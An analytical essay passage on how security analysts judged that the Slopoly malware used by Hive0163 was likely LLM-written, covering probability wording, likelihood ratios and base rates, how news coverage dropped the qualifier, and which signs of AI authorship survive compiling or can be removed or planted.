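Even analysts who have an official scale may not follow it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" without a percentage in mind. X-Force may likewise mean only that an LLM is more likely than a person to have written Slopoly.

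#### "Likely" and "strongly suggests"

X-Force's two phrases can be consistent, because "likely" describes the conclusion and "strongly suggests" describes the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 is fairly strong, but if the base rate is 10%, the conclusion is still only 63% probable.

X-Force probably did not intend this distinction. Later in the same report, it gives Slopoly as an example of script-based malware that may contain "several obvious giveaways", which sounds more certain than "likely". In an earlier X-Force report, *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution*, Mühr and Fasulo call it "likely" that a criminal group used LLMs to create its phishing emails, then assert "a high likelihood" of the same thing. An analyst following a strict scale would avoid switching between such terms.

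That earlier report also describes a test that X-Force doesn't report for Slopoly. In June 2024 the analysts found a Python tool for altering hacked websites and suspected that an LLM had written it because of its extensive Russian comments and its coding style. They asked an LLM for a script that did a similar job, and the result had similar comments. They concluded that an LLM had "likely" created the tool, the same word X-Force later used for Slopoly.

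The test shows that an LLM can readily produce such comments, but not how rarely human programmers write them, and the likelihood ratio depends on both. The analysts also wrote their request after reading the suspicious script, which may have made the LLM's output more similar to it.

### How headlines dropped the qualifier

Several news sites left "likely" out of their headlines but kept some doubt in the text. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI-generated Slopoly malware used in Interlock ransomware attack*, a repost of a story from the security news site BleepingComputer, states AI authorship as fact in the headline but says "likely created" in the opening sentence. SC Media, which took its account from BleepingComputer, has nearly the same headline but writes "believed to be" below it.

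Other sites were more careful. The trade site Cyber Security News kept the qualifier in its headline, and The Hacker News used "suspected" in its opening. But The Hacker News also quoted Mühr's unqualified phrase "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly", so X-Force's own wording contributed to the confusion.

The security news site teiss also attaches the qualifier to the wrong claim. It writes that Hive0163 "likely used" AI-generated malware, which implies doubt about whether the group used it. X-Force directly observed the group using Slopoly but was uncertain whether AI wrote the code.

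News coverage can also change details. SC Media says X-Force noted an "unusual code structure", which isn't among the traits in X-Force's report. The OECD database entry treats a news article's mention that an LLM helped develop Slopoly as sufficient to class it as an AI incident.

All this coverage is based on X-Force's analysis of one script. Ten articles repeating the finding are no stronger evidence for it than one article, because they would probably have appeared whether or not X-Force was right.

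### Which signs will last

Uniform log messages and emojis, two of the signs Lindsay Kaye described in her November 2026 interview with Zorz, can survive compiling as part of the text a program displays or records.

Analysts usually read compiled programs with a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs an approximate version of the source code. Kaye says decompiling loses a lot of context, and that obfuscation makes AI authorship even harder to judge. Analysts also have difficulty telling whether a malware author invented an obfuscation technique or got it from an AI.

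Kaye warns that not all code with these features is AI-generated. A placeholder name such as "MyWindowClass" suggests only that the malware's author didn't write that part, which could have come from a website or an LLM. Logging would be the Slopoly trait most likely to remain useful after compiling, provided the messages were distinctive.

Kaye also describes a sign of AI use that appears across many files. In advertising fraud, campaigns that once involved tens of apps now involve hundreds, many with shared technical features. A sudden increase may point to AI even when each app looks ordinary, though a template could also cause one. Analysts can't look for this sign in Slopoly because X-Force recovered only one copy.

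IBM X-Force expects LLM-written malware to become harder to spot. It also predicts "ephemeral malware", which attackers use once and then have a model rewrite. Analysts often connect attacks by finding shared code, so ephemeral malware would make it harder to identify a common developer. Even then, the link between Slopoly and Hive0163 would still hold because it depends mainly on the other tools in the attack.

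The traits will probably also become weaker evidence of AI authorship in scripts. Users can ask a model for terse code without comments, and fewer programmers will write code without any AI help. The base rate, however, will probably rise. If it reached 60% and the combined ratio fell to 3, the probability would be 82%, close to the 84% in the earlier example. Analysts could be about as confident that a script was AI-written, but their confidence would depend much less on the script itself.

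### Removed and planted signs

An attacker can remove the comments from a script with a simple tool before using it, and some already edit their code to look less suspicious. According to Sophos, the developer of the Slack-controlled trojan changed the project's internal name from "rat-agent" to the blander "svc". A script without comments is therefore only weak evidence of a human author, and it becomes weaker the more often attackers clean up AI-written code.

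A skilled developer might also plant signs of AI to look like a beginner, or have a model rewrite a script to hide a recognisable style. In the second case the signs would be genuine, because a model would have produced the final text, but a person would have designed the program.

Planting weakens a sign most when people almost never leave that sign by accident. Suppose that a chatbot's citation marker appears in 5% of AI-written scripts and, by chance, in 0.01% of human-written ones, a ratio of 500. If one human author in a thousand planted such a marker, the ratio would fall to about 45. The same amount of planting would barely affect the ratio of 4 for tidy code, because many people write tidy code anyway.

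There is little reason to suspect that the attackers planted the signs of AI authorship in Slopoly. They left other tools that pointed to Hive0163, so disguising who wrote the script would have done little to hide the group. Someone who wanted the script to look AI-written could also have added a much clearer sign than good variable names.
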